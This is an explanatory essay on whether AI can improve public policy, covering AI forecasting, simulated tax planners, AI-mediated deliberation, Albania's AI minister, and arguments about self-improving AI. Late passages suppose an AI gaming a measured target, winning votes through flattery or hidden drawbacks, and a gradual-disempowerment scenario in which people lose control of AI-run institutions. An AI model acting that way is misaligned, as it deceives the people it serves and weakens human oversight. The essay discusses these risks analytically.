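In the ForecastBench and Metaculus results, the best AI systems predict about as well as the best human forecasters and much better than ordinary people. They are also much faster. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) recalls doubting in 2025 that language models could compete, and now says that one can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. He works with an AI forecasting company, Preseen, whose system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question. A ministry that could not hire a team of superforecasters for every minor decision could afford to use an AI system instead.

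However, the results mostly concern the near future. The questions in the spring Metaculus contest all had answers by the end of May. Nobody has shown that a system that predicts a company's quarterly sales well can predict the state of a pension fund in 2056.

### A forecast is not a decision

Even an accurate forecast may not tell a government what to do. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) distinguishes ordinary forecasts from conditional and causal ones. An ordinary forecast might predict whether crime will rise next year, and a conditional one whether crime will be higher if the city hires more police. Cities often hire police because crime is already rising, so the correct conditional forecast may be higher crime even if the new officers prevent a lot of it. A mayor deciding whether to hire them needs a causal forecast, which compares how much crime the same city would have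 over the same period with and without the new officers.

In a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year before Alexander wrote, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he consulted thought AI had probably improved but was still behind the best superforecasters. They suggested building causal forecasts from many conditional ones, by asking for the probability of each outcome under every combination of relevant circumstances. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team but manageable for a machine. The method fails if it leaves out a circumstance that matters.

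Checking a causal forecast is harder still, because a city cannot both hire the officers and not hire them. The institute is using *Freeciv*, a computer game about building civilisations, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. This should show whether a system can distinguish between the kinds of question, though a game with fixed rules is much simpler than a city.

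In bail cases, a risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date if released. It does not show whether a text message the day before would get him to court, so a judge who knows only the score may jail someone who just needed a reminder. Policy design includes thinking of options like the reminder, which takes more than forecasting.

Decisions also depend on which errors are worse. Let p be the probability that a defendant will miss court, M the harm if he does, and J the harm of jailing someone who would have turned up. Leaving other costs aside, jailing him does less expected harm than releasing him when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × J, or

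p > J ÷ (J + M).

If the two harms are equal, the judge should jail anyone whose risk is above 50%. If needless jailing is four times as bad as the other harm, the threshold rises to 80%. Two judges who accept the same forecast of 60% can therefore reach opposite decisions without either being wrong about the facts.

Some of the judges Stevenson and Doleac studied seem to have disagreed with the algorithm in this way. They tended to be lenient towards young defendants, although young people are more likely to reoffend. Youth therefore raises a defendant's score on a prediction tool, which favours a longer sentence, while many people think a nineteen-year-old deserves a shorter one.

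## Can machines design policies or find agreement better than people do?

Designing a policy means choosing rules that still work once people respond in their own interest. Economists call this mechanism design. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of AI research on the subject, gives the example of a sealed-bid auction. If the winner pays their own bid, buyers do best by bidding less than the item is worth to them, but if the winner pays the second-highest bid, buyers can do no better than to bid its full worth to them.

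Tax rules are much harder to work out on paper, and governments can rarely experiment with them. Since 2020, researchers have used AI to search for such rules, first in simulated economies and later with human players.

### Taxes in a simulated economy

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulation in which four or ten AI workers gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. Some workers are more skilled builders and earn far more. An AI planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket at the start of each of ten simulated years, and the program shares the revenue equally among the workers.

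Workers and planner all learn by trial and error. A worker's reward rises with its coins after tax and falls with the labour it does. In one version of the experiment, the planner's reward is

equality × productivity.

Productivity is total income. Equality is 1 minus the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything.

Learning is unstable because every change in the tax rates changes the best way to work. If the planner starts learning too early, it also learns from behaviour that reflects the workers' inexperience rather than its taxes. Zheng and colleagues therefore let the workers practise under random taxes before the planner began to learn.

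The main rival was a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It gives the best tax rate on an extra dollar of income as

T′ = (1 − G) ÷ (1 − G + a × e).

- G is the value society places on an extra dollar for people above that income, compared with a dollar for the average person.
- a describes the shape of the income distribution, and is larger when few people earn much more than that income.
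- e is the elasticity of income, the percentage by which people's income rises when the share of each extra dollar they keep rises by 1%.

If G is 0.5 and a is 2, an elasticity of 0.25 gives a tax rate of 50%, and an elasticity of 1 gives 20%. The tax rate therefore depends heavily on how strongly people respond to taxes, which is hard to measure.

In a simple economy that met the Saez formula's assumptions, the AI planner set nearly the same taxes as the formula. In the world with trade, equality times productivity was higher under the planner's taxes than under the Saez taxes, by 12% with four workers and 8.6% with ten. An earlier version of the work (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) reported a gain of 16%.

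The formula did worse because it assumes that one person's response to a tax does not affect anyone else. In the simulation, the best builder bought less wood and stone when its tax rose, which lowered prices and reduced the incomes of the poorest workers. The planner's taxes also still worked when high earners learned to move income between years to pay less tax.

The researchers chose the objective, and their choice affected which taxes scored best. The Saez taxes always beat a version of the American federal schedule when welfare was measured by giving more weight to workers with low incomes, but the American schedule often scored higher when the measure was equality times productivity.

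The 2020 version also tested the taxes on people, who were paid about $20 an hour to play the game online in groups of four. The AI's tax schedule only matched the Saez taxes on equality times productivity, though it did better on welfare weighted towards poorer players. The researchers turned off trading because they could not make a usable interface for it. This removed the interactions that had given the AI much of its advantage, so the test does not show how its taxes would perform among people who trade. Training on simulated workers had also not prepared the planner for some players' behavior, such as trapping others in corners.

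Tacchetti and colleagues point out that the original planner's tax rates exceeded 50% at every income level and reached 80% for some lower earners. Few governments would consider such a schedule. Zheng and colleagues write that their conclusions are not meant for the real world. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), which applied the method to pandemic policy using real data, also does not endorse using its results for actual policymaking.

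Later projects replaced the simple workers with language models. In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), 100 simulated workers have ages, jobs and opinions modelled on the American population. One is an entrepreneur who sees higher taxes as a punishment for success. A language model proposes tax changes and revises them based on how the workers respond. Its tax schedule raised the researchers' measure of welfare by 93% over current American rates, but a tuned version of the Saez approach raised it by 114%. The measure divides each worker's utility by their income, so it strongly favours gains to the poor, which probably explains part of both improvements.

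*TaxAgent* (2025) reports that another language-model planner did beat the Saez formula, again in simulation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the AI Economist's ranking of tax systems depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on which taxpayer responses the simulation allows. Real taxpayers can emigrate, hide income or vote the government out, so a tax that looks best in a simulation without these options may be a poor choice in practice.

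### Can simulated people stand in for real ones?

Language models can give very lifelike answers to survey questions. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether this is enough to make them useful for trying out policies. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries had received one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or none. They had three language models simulate each person's beliefs, support for climate policies and willingness to act.

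On individual answers, the models' average error was only 7% larger than that of simple regressions fitted to the real data. But their error on the effects of the messages was more than twice as large, about 9 percentage points compared with just over 4. Suppose, for example, that a message raises real support for a policy from 60% to 62%, while a simulation shows it rising from 57% to 67%. The simulation is never off by more than five points, but it makes the message look five times as effective as it is.

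The researchers then chose the prompt that made the answers most lifelike, as someone without experimental results might do. This made the estimates of the effects less accurate in eight of nine comparisons. One reason is that the simulated people acted on their beliefs too consistently. The correlation between believing in climate change and acting on it was 0.11 among real participants, but between 0.39 and 0.75 in one model's simulated answers, depending on the prompt.

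The three models were small and fairly old, and newer ones may do better. But the result shows that simulations should be judged by whether they predict the change a policy causes. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) illustrates how hard that is to check. Its simulated population predicted movement during the Covid-19 pandemic with 20.7% less error on average than a statistical model, though it did worse for time at home, grocery shopping and public transport. It also estimated that looser rules in April 2020 would have cut the share of people staying home from 93% to 73%. Those looser rules were not in force that month, so the study could check only that the estimate was plausible.

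### A rule that players vote for

A designer can ask people which rule they prefer instead of choosing a formula for welfare. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) did this with an investment game in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*. In each of ten rounds, four players receive coins and decide how many to pay into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule then divides it among the players. One player always receives 10 coins a round, while the other three may receive as few as 2.

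Suppose the richest player pays in 5 of their 10 coins, and the other three each pay in both of theirs. The fund of 11 coins grows to 17.6, and three familiar rules would divide it very differently.

| Rule | Richest player receives | Each other player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins paid in | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of their coins paid in | 2.5 | 5.0 |

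Under equal shares, a player gets back only 0.4 of a coin for each coin paid in, so players are tempted to pay in nothing and take a share of what the others contribute. Sharing out the money in proportion to the coins each player paid in removes the temptation but keeps the rich player far ahead. The third rule favours players who have very little and give much of it, but gives the richest player little reason to contribute. In the experiments, the poorer players learned to pay in more under this rule, while the richest did not.

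To find a more popular rule, the researchers recorded people playing the game and trained neural networks to imitate their play and their votes. An AI planner then learned a rule that won as many of these simulated votes as possible. The researchers tested the rule on new people, added the new games to the data and repeated the process.

The resulting rule was close to the third one in the table, but returned almost nothing to players who paid in less than about half their coins. New players tried it and a rival rule, then voted on which to use for another round with real money at stake. The AI's rule won 66.2% of votes against equal shares, 60.8% against proportional payment and 54.5% against the third rule. When players started with the most unequal numbers of coins, it had no reliable advantage over the third rule.

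Another test showed the value of learning from real people. The researchers trained a second planner on rational simulated players who cared only about their own winnings. When starting coins were unequal, its rule paid out mainly to the three poorer players, whose votes should have been enough for a majority. But the richest human players soon stopped contributing, which hurt everyone, so 57.2% of voters preferred the original AI's rule.

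Koster and colleagues also compared their AI with 61 human referees, former players whom they trained for about an hour and paid £2 for each vote they won. Of the new players who tried both, 63.3% preferred the AI's rule. The referees had a good incentive but little experience, and the result might have been closer against economists who design such rules for a living.

The votes came from online players in a short game, and the researchers decided that a simple majority should win. A voter in a real election has to consider effects on children, public services and people who cannot vote. The learned rule is easier to inspect than many AI systems because the researchers gave the planner no memory, which let them draw the whole rule as a chart and see why it worked.

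Later work has made the method less dependent on its designers. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a version that starts from a random rule and improves it through repeated rounds of human votes. After about seven rounds, players preferred its rule to strong human-designed rules. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), an AI planner handed out a shared resource that players could return with interest or keep. The planner was trained to maximize the total return rather than votes, and its rule kept human players contributing.

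*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning* (2026) reaches a similar compromise in simulated networks, where equal shares can weaken the incentive to contribute and strictly proportional shares can trap poorer members. But Tacchetti and colleagues warn that people who know their choices will train the system may change their behavior to influence its rule. This danger is much greater for a tax system than for a game played for a few pounds. They judge that the field is still largely at the proof-of-concept stage.

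### Drafting a statement that a divided group accepts

Sometimes the hard part is reaching agreement. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a public consultation on how to allocate donated kidneys in the United States. Doctors and patient groups praised the outcome, but the process took 20 years.

The Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is Google DeepMind's attempt to speed up such discussions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on British political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The procedure takes about 15 minutes per question:

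1. Each member of a small group, usually of five, privately writes a paragraph giving an opinion and reasons.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these paragraphs.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts. The software combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes in an election.
4. The members rank the leading drafts themselves, and then write criticisms of the winner.
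5. The system produces revised statements from the criticisms, and the members rank these too. Finally, they choose between the best original statement and the best revision.

The simulated election in step 3 did more than any other part of the system to make the statements popular. The revisions also helped, and members preferred the revised statement about two-thirds of the time. Groups were less divided afterwards, but not when members exchanged opinions without a mediator.

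The experiments had 5,734 participants, but the comparison with human mediators involved only 439 of them, in 75 groups. Members preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were about a fifth longer, but members endorsed them more strongly even after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, though no better at including the minority's view.

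The human mediators were ordinary participants, picked at random, who received some training and a bonus for each statement that won. They could not revise their statements after criticism, whereas a professional mediator would normally talk to each side, ask what it would accept and revise the proposal. The experiment therefore shows that the machine drafts better than a briefly trained amateur, but not how it compares with a good professional.

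Tessler and colleagues put more weight on speed and scale than on outperforming people. The machine takes seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes, and it could in principle take in opinions from a very large group. But the participants would still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) tries to remove this work by giving each person an AI representative to deliberate for them. This saves time, but a person who never reads the discussion can't be persuaded by it, or notice when the representative has misunderstood them.

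Critics also question the machine's objective. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that the machine treats consensus as the purpose of discussion, which Habermas himself did not do. Agreement may also leave the practical question open, since a group split over the voting age might all endorse a statement that young people deserve a greater say without settling whether 16-year-olds can vote. The researchers ran a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of British residents, but it was an experiment, not part of lawmaking.

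### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would become a minister and take over public procurement, the state's purchasing of goods and services. According to Particle.news' *Albania Appoints AI ‘Minister’ Diella to Run Public Tenders*, he said that decisions on tenders would move from ministries to Diella step by step. Officials can favour friends and relatives, and Rama joked that Diella has no cousins. He promised that tenders would be completely free of corruption.

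Diella's legal position was much weaker than its title suggested. The German broadcaster DW reports that the president's decree of 15 September approved a cabinet of 16 members that did not include Diella. The decree instead made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". A politician therefore chose the system's objective and kept authority over it. DESIblitz also reports that the government had not deployed Diella as an autonomous decision-maker.

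Diella began in January 2025 as an assistant on the government's public services website, where officials say it helped issue about 36,600 documents before its appointment. Issuing a document involves checking that a request meets fixed conditions, which is a different kind of work from judging whether a suspiciously cheap bidder for a road contract can really build the road.

Albania's government also uses AI to translate legislation and bring it into line with European Union law, according to Brojka's *AI in public Procurement* (2026). McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member* describes plans for 83 AI assistants, each serving one member of parliament, which the government expected to have working by the end of 2026. They would transcribe sessions, brief members on what they had missed and suggest replies in debates. These jobs are mostly clerical and advisory,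 and members would still cast the votes.

Procurement would be a good place to test AI in government, because some of the results are measurable. A ministry could randomly assign similar tenders either to officials alone or to officials with an AI adviser, then compare the prices, the number of bidders and what auditors later found. Someone would also have to check how the tenders were written, since an official can rig a contract by setting conditions that only one company meets. An AI that scored the bids impartially would still pick that company. The comparison should include a well-run procurement office as well as the existing one, because an AI could do better than a corrupt office and still perform poorly.

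## What could stop better judgement from solving social problems?

Researchers who test machines on forecasts or tax rules choose the question and decide how to score the answers, but in politics people argue over both. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) called nearly all questions of public policy "wicked" problems, meaning tricky rather than immoral. They contrasted these with "tame" problems, such as solving an equation or forcing checkmate in five moves, where anyone who knows the rules can tell whether an answer is right.

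Rittel and Webber use poverty as an example. If poverty means low income, its cause might be a weak regional economy, a lack of skills or poor health. An official who blames a lack of skills has already mostly settled on better schools as the remedy, while one who blames poor health will look to clinics. Nobody can therefore write a neutral description of the problem first and then hand it to an adviser to solve. Rittel and Webber saw the same difficulty in the optimisation models of their day. The wicked part was deciding what to measure and which options to allow, which somebody had to do before the computer could start work.

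Policies are also hard to undo. A city cannot build a motorway to see how it works and then take it away, and an experimental curriculum affects its pupils into adult life.

Rittel and Webber went too far when they concluded that the search for a scientific basis for social policy "is bound to fail". In another of their examples, a city hires more police, arrests go up, and crime keeps rising, though slightly more slowly than the economy grows. Supporters can say crime would otherwise have risen faster, and opponents can say the policy failed. Rittel and Webber thought people would pick whichever explanation suited their intentions. But how fast crime would have risen without the new officers is a factual question, and economists have since made progress on it by comparing cities that received money for police with similar cities that did not.

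An AI system that was good at predicting the effects of policies could narrow the dispute further. 80,000 Hours also hopes that AI fact-checkers could be more reliable and impartial than people, though they would settle few disputes unless both sides trusted them. Voters would still have to decide how many extra street searches they would accept in exchange for a fall in burglary.

### When a group has no consistent preference

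An AI adviser could leave such choices to the public and ask everyone what they want. Even if everyone answers honestly, the group might have no consistent preference. Suppose three voters rank three uses for spare public money.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Hospital | School | Tax cut |
| Ben | School | Tax cut | Hospital |
| Cleo | Tax cut | Hospital | School |

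Ana and Cleo prefer the hospital to the school, so the hospital wins that vote by two to one. Ana and Ben prefer the school to the tax cut, so the school wins by the same margin. But Ben and Cleo prefer the tax cut to the hospital, so each option loses to one of the others. Whoever sets the order of the votes can then choose the result. A chair who wants the hospital first holds the vote between the school and the tax cut, which the school wins, and then puts the school against the hospital.

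The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that this is not just a defect of majority voting. In its standard form, his theorem concerns any rule that turns voters' rankings of three or more options into a group ranking without circles. It shows that no such rule can meet all of these conditions for every possible combination of rankings:

- If every voter prefers one option to another, so does the group.
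- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how each voter ranks those two, and not on where a third option comes.
- There is no dictator, a voter whose preferences the group always adopts whatever the others want.

More intelligence cannot get around a mathematical proof. For example, the simulated election inside the Habermas Machine has to break at least one of the proof's conditions.

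The theorem is less damaging in practice than it may sound, because many combinations of rankings cause no trouble. If all voters place the options on the same line, such as from low to high spending, and each prefers options closer to their own favourite, majority voting does not produce circles. Rankings also leave out how strongly people feel. If the hospital would save Ana's life and the other two hardly care, a rule that counted strength of feeling could choose the hospital. But the rule would have to compare different people's feelings, and voters could exaggerate theirs.

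AI could also look for a fourth option, such as a smaller hospital with a modest tax cut, that most voters prefer to any of the original three. This is probably its most useful contribution, since people often stop looking for alternatives once they have taken sides. But some disputes have no acceptable compromise, and a new option can create a new circle.

### Knowledge that does not reach the centre

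In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek raised a difficulty about facts rather than values. Much useful knowledge is about particular places and moments. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half-empty, and an estate agent knows of a house that will be available only this week. The statistics that reach a central planner omit such details because they lump together goods that differ in location and quality.

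Prices let people act on one another's knowledge without collecting it in one place. In Hayek's example, the price of tin rises because a source has disappeared or somebody has found a new use for the metal. Manufacturers all over the world then use less tin or switch to substitutes, and hardly any of them need to know why the price rose.

Hayek was arguing against central planning, so the argument applies much more to an AI that runs a whole economy than to one that advises a minister. His objection also depends partly on the assumption that knowledge has to reach the planner as statistics. A language model could read ten million messages from foremen about idle machines without first reducing them to averages. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig have argued that AI may favour more central control, because it can record know-how that used to stay with the people on the spot and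 can process far more of it.

Two obstacles to gathering information would remain. Some know-how is never put into words. A nurse, for example, may sense that a patient is getting worse before she can say why. People also have reasons to hide what they know, and faster processing does not change those reasons. A factory manager who expects the planner to raise his quota will keep quiet about an idle machine, whereas one who can rent it out will advertise it.

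Hayek thought that even a single mind with all the facts would have to attach something like a price to each scarce resource, because it could not rework the entire plan after every small change. A very capable AI planner might therefore imitate a market. AI can also help without a central planner, by directly advising people such as shippers and estate agents.

### Remedies that governments do not adopt

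Prices work badly when they leave out a cost, as they do with pollution. To correct this for greenhouse gases, most economists recommend charging for emissions. At $50 a tonne, a factory that can cut its emissions for $20 a tonne will do so, and one that would have to spend $80 will pay the charge. The government does not need to know which factory is which, so the policy uses the local knowledge that Hayek thought planners lacked.

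In 2019 more than 3,500 American economists signed a statement calling for a national carbon tax whose revenue would be returned to citizens in equal payments, but Congress did not act on it.

Voters in Washington State had already turned down two similar proposals. In 2016, about 59% voted against a carbon tax that would have returned most of the money by cutting other taxes. Some environmental groups had refused to support it because they wanted the state to spend the money on clean energy and poorer communities. A 2018 proposal would have spent the money roughly that way. Opponents, mainly oil companies, spent about $31 million campaigning against it, and about 57% voted no.

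Better advice on the economics of carbon taxes would probably not have changed either result much. The first proposal divided people who agreed that emissions should fall but disagreed about who should get the money. The second faced a common political problem, where a few people stand to lose a lot and many stand to gain a little. For example, a policy might cost each of five companies $40 million and benefit each of five million residents by $100. The residents would gain $500 million in total, while the companies would lose $200 million. But each company would have good reason to spend millions on fighting the policy, while few residents would give up a week to campaign for $100.

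A bargain is possible in principle, since the residents could compensate the companies in full and still be $300 million better off. AI negotiation tools could help find one by estimating the companies' real losses. 80,000 Hours describes tools for "structured transparency", which would let the parties to an agreement check particular facts about each other without seeing everything else. A company might use such a tool to show what the charge would cost it without opening its accounts to competitors.

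The bargain could still fail. Voters may object to paying polluters, and the companies may reasonably doubt that the next government will keep paying, since Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012 and repealed it in 2014. The companies would also have AI. 80,000 Hours expects the most powerful groups to get the best tools by default, so it wants such tools to be widely available.

Washington eventually reached a deal without AI. In 2021 its legislature passed a law that limits total emissions and makes large polluters obtain permits, and in 2024 about 62% of voters chose to keep it. Blocked remedies can eventually pass, and AI might shorten the delay. But there is little evidence yet on how much it would help in a real political conflict, where some participants don't want a deal.

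### Who answers for the decision?

A government might know the best policy and have the votes to pass it, yet have no right to let a machine impose it. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in public decisions. He argues that legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder. He thinks results matter too, because a procedure can treat everybody with respect and still lead to terrible decisions.

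Danaher illustrates the problem with Amazon's warehouses, where software stores each item wherever there is shelf space, so very different products end up side by side. The workers know that the purpose is efficiency, but they cannot find anything without the software. A tax office could treat citizens in a similar way if it told them only that an algorithm picks out likely tax evaders. Danaher thinks people must be able to examine and challenge the factors that led the system to pick them out. He thinks this is difficult because companies and governments keep their programs secret, programs that learn from data are hard to interpret, and each new algorithm interacts with many others.

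He does not conclude that people should simply refuse to use algorithms. Tax offices are often short of staff, and a program that finds patterns of evasion could help pay for public services. It might also be less biased than the officials it assists, if its designers take care not to build in their own prejudices.

The first premise is also open to doubt. Most people could not follow a central bank's reasons for raising interest rates, but they may accept its right to do so because parliament can question its governor and change the law. Perhaps people need to understand a decision mainly so that they can contest it, in which case a competent lawyer or auditor could understand it for them. Modern language models can also explain a decision in plain words, which few algorithms could do when Danaher was writing, but a model's explanation may not describe the process that produced the decision.

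In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address to AI experts on 30 October, Pope Leo XIV (2026) warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure what people are responsible for and leave anyone harmed facing a faceless entity. He insisted that decisions about life, liberty and the use of force always stay under effective, informed and responsible human control.

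This rule allows AI advice, but it requires more than an official's signature. In the American bail research, most judges who overruled an algorithm did worse than the algorithm would have, so their control was hardly well informed. Leo XIV said that many of the right ethical principles are already known, and that the most urgent need may be for institutions to apply them. He wants independent oversight, and ways for people to challenge decisions and get a remedy. Albania's arrangement for Diella at least names the prime minister as responsible, but a company that unfairly lost a contract would also need somewhere to appeal.

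Many people seem less worried about handing power to machines. In 2021 researchers at IE University in Madrid found that 51% of Europeans supported giving some seats in their national parliament to an algorithm. Support reached 66% in Spain, but 69% of people in Britain were opposed. In a 2019 survey by the same university, only 25% of Europeans favoured letting AI make important decisions about running their country. The questions were different, so the rise may be due more to wording than to a change of opinion. Both surveys came before ChatGPT, and respondents may have been expressing dislike of politicians more than trust in AI. Even a large majority in favour would not fully answer Danaher, who wants people to be able to question the system after they have accepted it.

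### Hitting the target without achieving the purpose

Somebody has to give an AI system a goal, usually a measurable one. The system can then improve the measured result without achieving what people wanted. Human organisations do this too. When English hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours of arrival, some left patients waiting in ambulances outside, because the four hours were counted only from when a patient came in.

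A more powerful search can widen the gap between the measurement and the purpose. Suppose a policy's score is

S = V + E,

where V is its true value and E is the error in measuring it. To keep the example simple, let V and E be independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The expected true value of a policy with score S is then S ÷ 2, because half the variation in scores comes from error.

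- A planner who picks the best-scoring policy out of 10 gets an average score of about 2.2 and a true value of about 1.1.
- A machine that picks the best out of a million gets an average score of about 6.9 and a true value of about 3.4.

The larger search finds a much better policy, but it also overstates the policy's value by about 3.4, compared with 1.1 for the smaller search. An imperfect measure is still well worth using in this case. The problem is worse if a few policies score extremely high by exploiting the measure, as the hospitals did with their ambulances. A planner who looks at ten options may never find such a trick, but a machine that looks at a million is likely to find it and rank it first.

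One remedy is to let people judge the results instead of fixing a formula in advance. Democratic AI did this by asking players to vote on its rules for sharing money. But votes are also a measure, and a system could win them with flattery or by hiding drawbacks that appear later. Another remedy is to use the AI's own understanding of the goal. A language model can work out that a waiting-time target exists to get patients treated, and can list ways for a hospital to cheat. But better judgement alone does not guarantee that the model will avoid such tricks when its own score depends on them, because that also depends on its training.

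### If institutions stop needing people

Even if designers choose good aims for their AI systems, the public might later lose influence over those systems. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes this argument, which Jedlička describes and criticises in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). In the scenario, AI replaces workers, takes over economic decisions and produces much of the culture that shapes people's opinions. Governments run by AI become efficient but give citizens little part in governing. This could happen without any machine seizing power. Institutions serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and a state that got its revenue from automated companies could ignore a general strike.

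Rittel and Webber warned in 1973 that computerising an office could make it cheaper to run but harder to reform, because the people who controlled the information would gain power and might resist later changes to their roles.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, accepts that wages could disappear but doubts that all people would lose power. Some people would still own the companies and receive the profits, and governments could tax anything that AI systems earned. Human customers would still choose which films and ideas to pay for. If AI systems were honest and well aligned, they would warn political leaders and company heads who were about to lose control. The notes therefore see a much more plausible danger in a small group of people holding most of the power. They add that a slow process would leave time to respond, and that handing decisions to aligned AI could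 be very good because people are often selfish and incompetent.

Defenders of the original argument reply that people can keep formal power after they lose real control. British officials still collect taxes in the name of the King, who has no say in how the government spends them. Someone who lives on dividends or state payments also depends on the government to protect them, and can't threaten to stop work if it doesn't.

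Jedlička has a different objection, that the scenario leaves out resistance. Kulveit and colleagues describe changes that reinforce one another, but people who see their influence shrinking may organise, and their opposition, which could be violent, could slow or reverse the process. The belief that very powerful AI is coming could also cause upheaval before the AI arrives, which Jedlička compares to a bank failing because enough customers believe it will. This is a reasonable correction to an account of steady decline, but resistance is most likely to work while employers and governments still need people. If the public waits until the harm is obvious, it may have lost much of its bargaining power.

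The disagreement over whether everybody or only most people would lose power matters less for social problems than it may seem. Leo XIV complained in August that AI tools are concentrated among large economic and technological players that states struggle to regulate, as Catholic Culture reported in *Pope applauds institute’s attention to AI*. An AI system that served a few such owners could forecast and negotiate very well and still leave everyone else no better off.

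## How does the argument for self-improving AI run, and does it go through?

Political obstacles to social reform, such as the need for a parliament to pass a carbon tax, do little to weaken the other large claim for HLAI, that it would improve itself. Building a better AI system requires only researchers, computers and an owner willing to pay for both.

The classic argument for self-improving AI comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which describes a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so it could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". He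 expected that machine to be built by 2000 and thought it would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry.

The weak point in Good's argument is the word "unquestionably". Suppose people build a machine that is 10% better than they are at designing machines. It builds one that is 5% better than itself, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine in the series designs a better one, just as Good said, but none is ever more than about 21% better than people. If each machine is instead 10% better than the last, the 49th is more than 100 times better than people. The argument works only if the gains continue without shrinking much, and nothing in it shows that they would. J. S. Hall makes a related point: a machine that merely equals people could presumably build its own equal, as people did, but it does not follow that either the machine or people could improve without limit.

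Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed a "seed AI". LessWrong's *Seed AI* describes it as a system that would start with minimal intelligence and rewrite its own source code, without human help, until it reached human level or beyond. To do so, it would have to get better at making improvements as well as at ordinary tasks.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, to illustrate why the returns matter. The reactor's behaviour depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced by splitting uranium atoms. While *k* was below 1, the number of neutrons rose a little and then levelled off. When *k* reached 1.0006, the number doubled every two minutes until the physicists shut the reactor down. Self-improving AI could likewise stall, grow steadily or accelerate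 rapidly, depending on how much further improvement each round made possible.

Yudkowsky's evidence that AI would explode comes partly from evolution, not from the reactor. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so greater intelligence apparently did not become drastically harder to produce. People have also never been able to use the gains from science to give themselves larger or faster brains, as AI could. But evolution works so differently from engineering that its pace is weak evidence of how hard an engineer, human or artificial, would find the next step.

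### From AI to AI++

The most careful version of the argument comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues from three premises:

1. There will be AI.
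2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.

"Soon" means within decades. Each premise also assumes that no obstacle, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build the next system, stops people or machines from using their abilities.

Chalmers supports the second premise by asking how people would produce AI. Copying a human brain neuron by neuron might work, but a more accurate copy would be no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is different, because engineers can usually improve the learning method or train the system for longer. Today's systems come from machine learning, so this premise looks stronger than it did in 2010.

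The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the best system people can design is 1.1 times as intelligent as they are, the thesis implies that it can design a system at least 1.1 times as intelligent as itself. After *n* steps, intelligence has grown by a factor of at least 1.1^*n*. This fills the gap in Good's argument, but only by assuming that the gains do not shrink. Chalmers accepts that the thesis may fail at some point, and notes that it only has to hold for long enough to reach AI++.

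The phrase "10% more intelligent" also needs a scale, and the argument can succeed on one scale and fail on another. Chalmers therefore gives a second version that relies not on general intelligence but on some particular ability, perhaps programming, that helps a system build successors with more of the same ability. Other abilities would grow only if they were linked to that one. Rapid growth in programming skill might greatly improve science without improving judgement about how to settle a border dispute, so even rapid self-improvement would not by itself show that AI could solve social problems.

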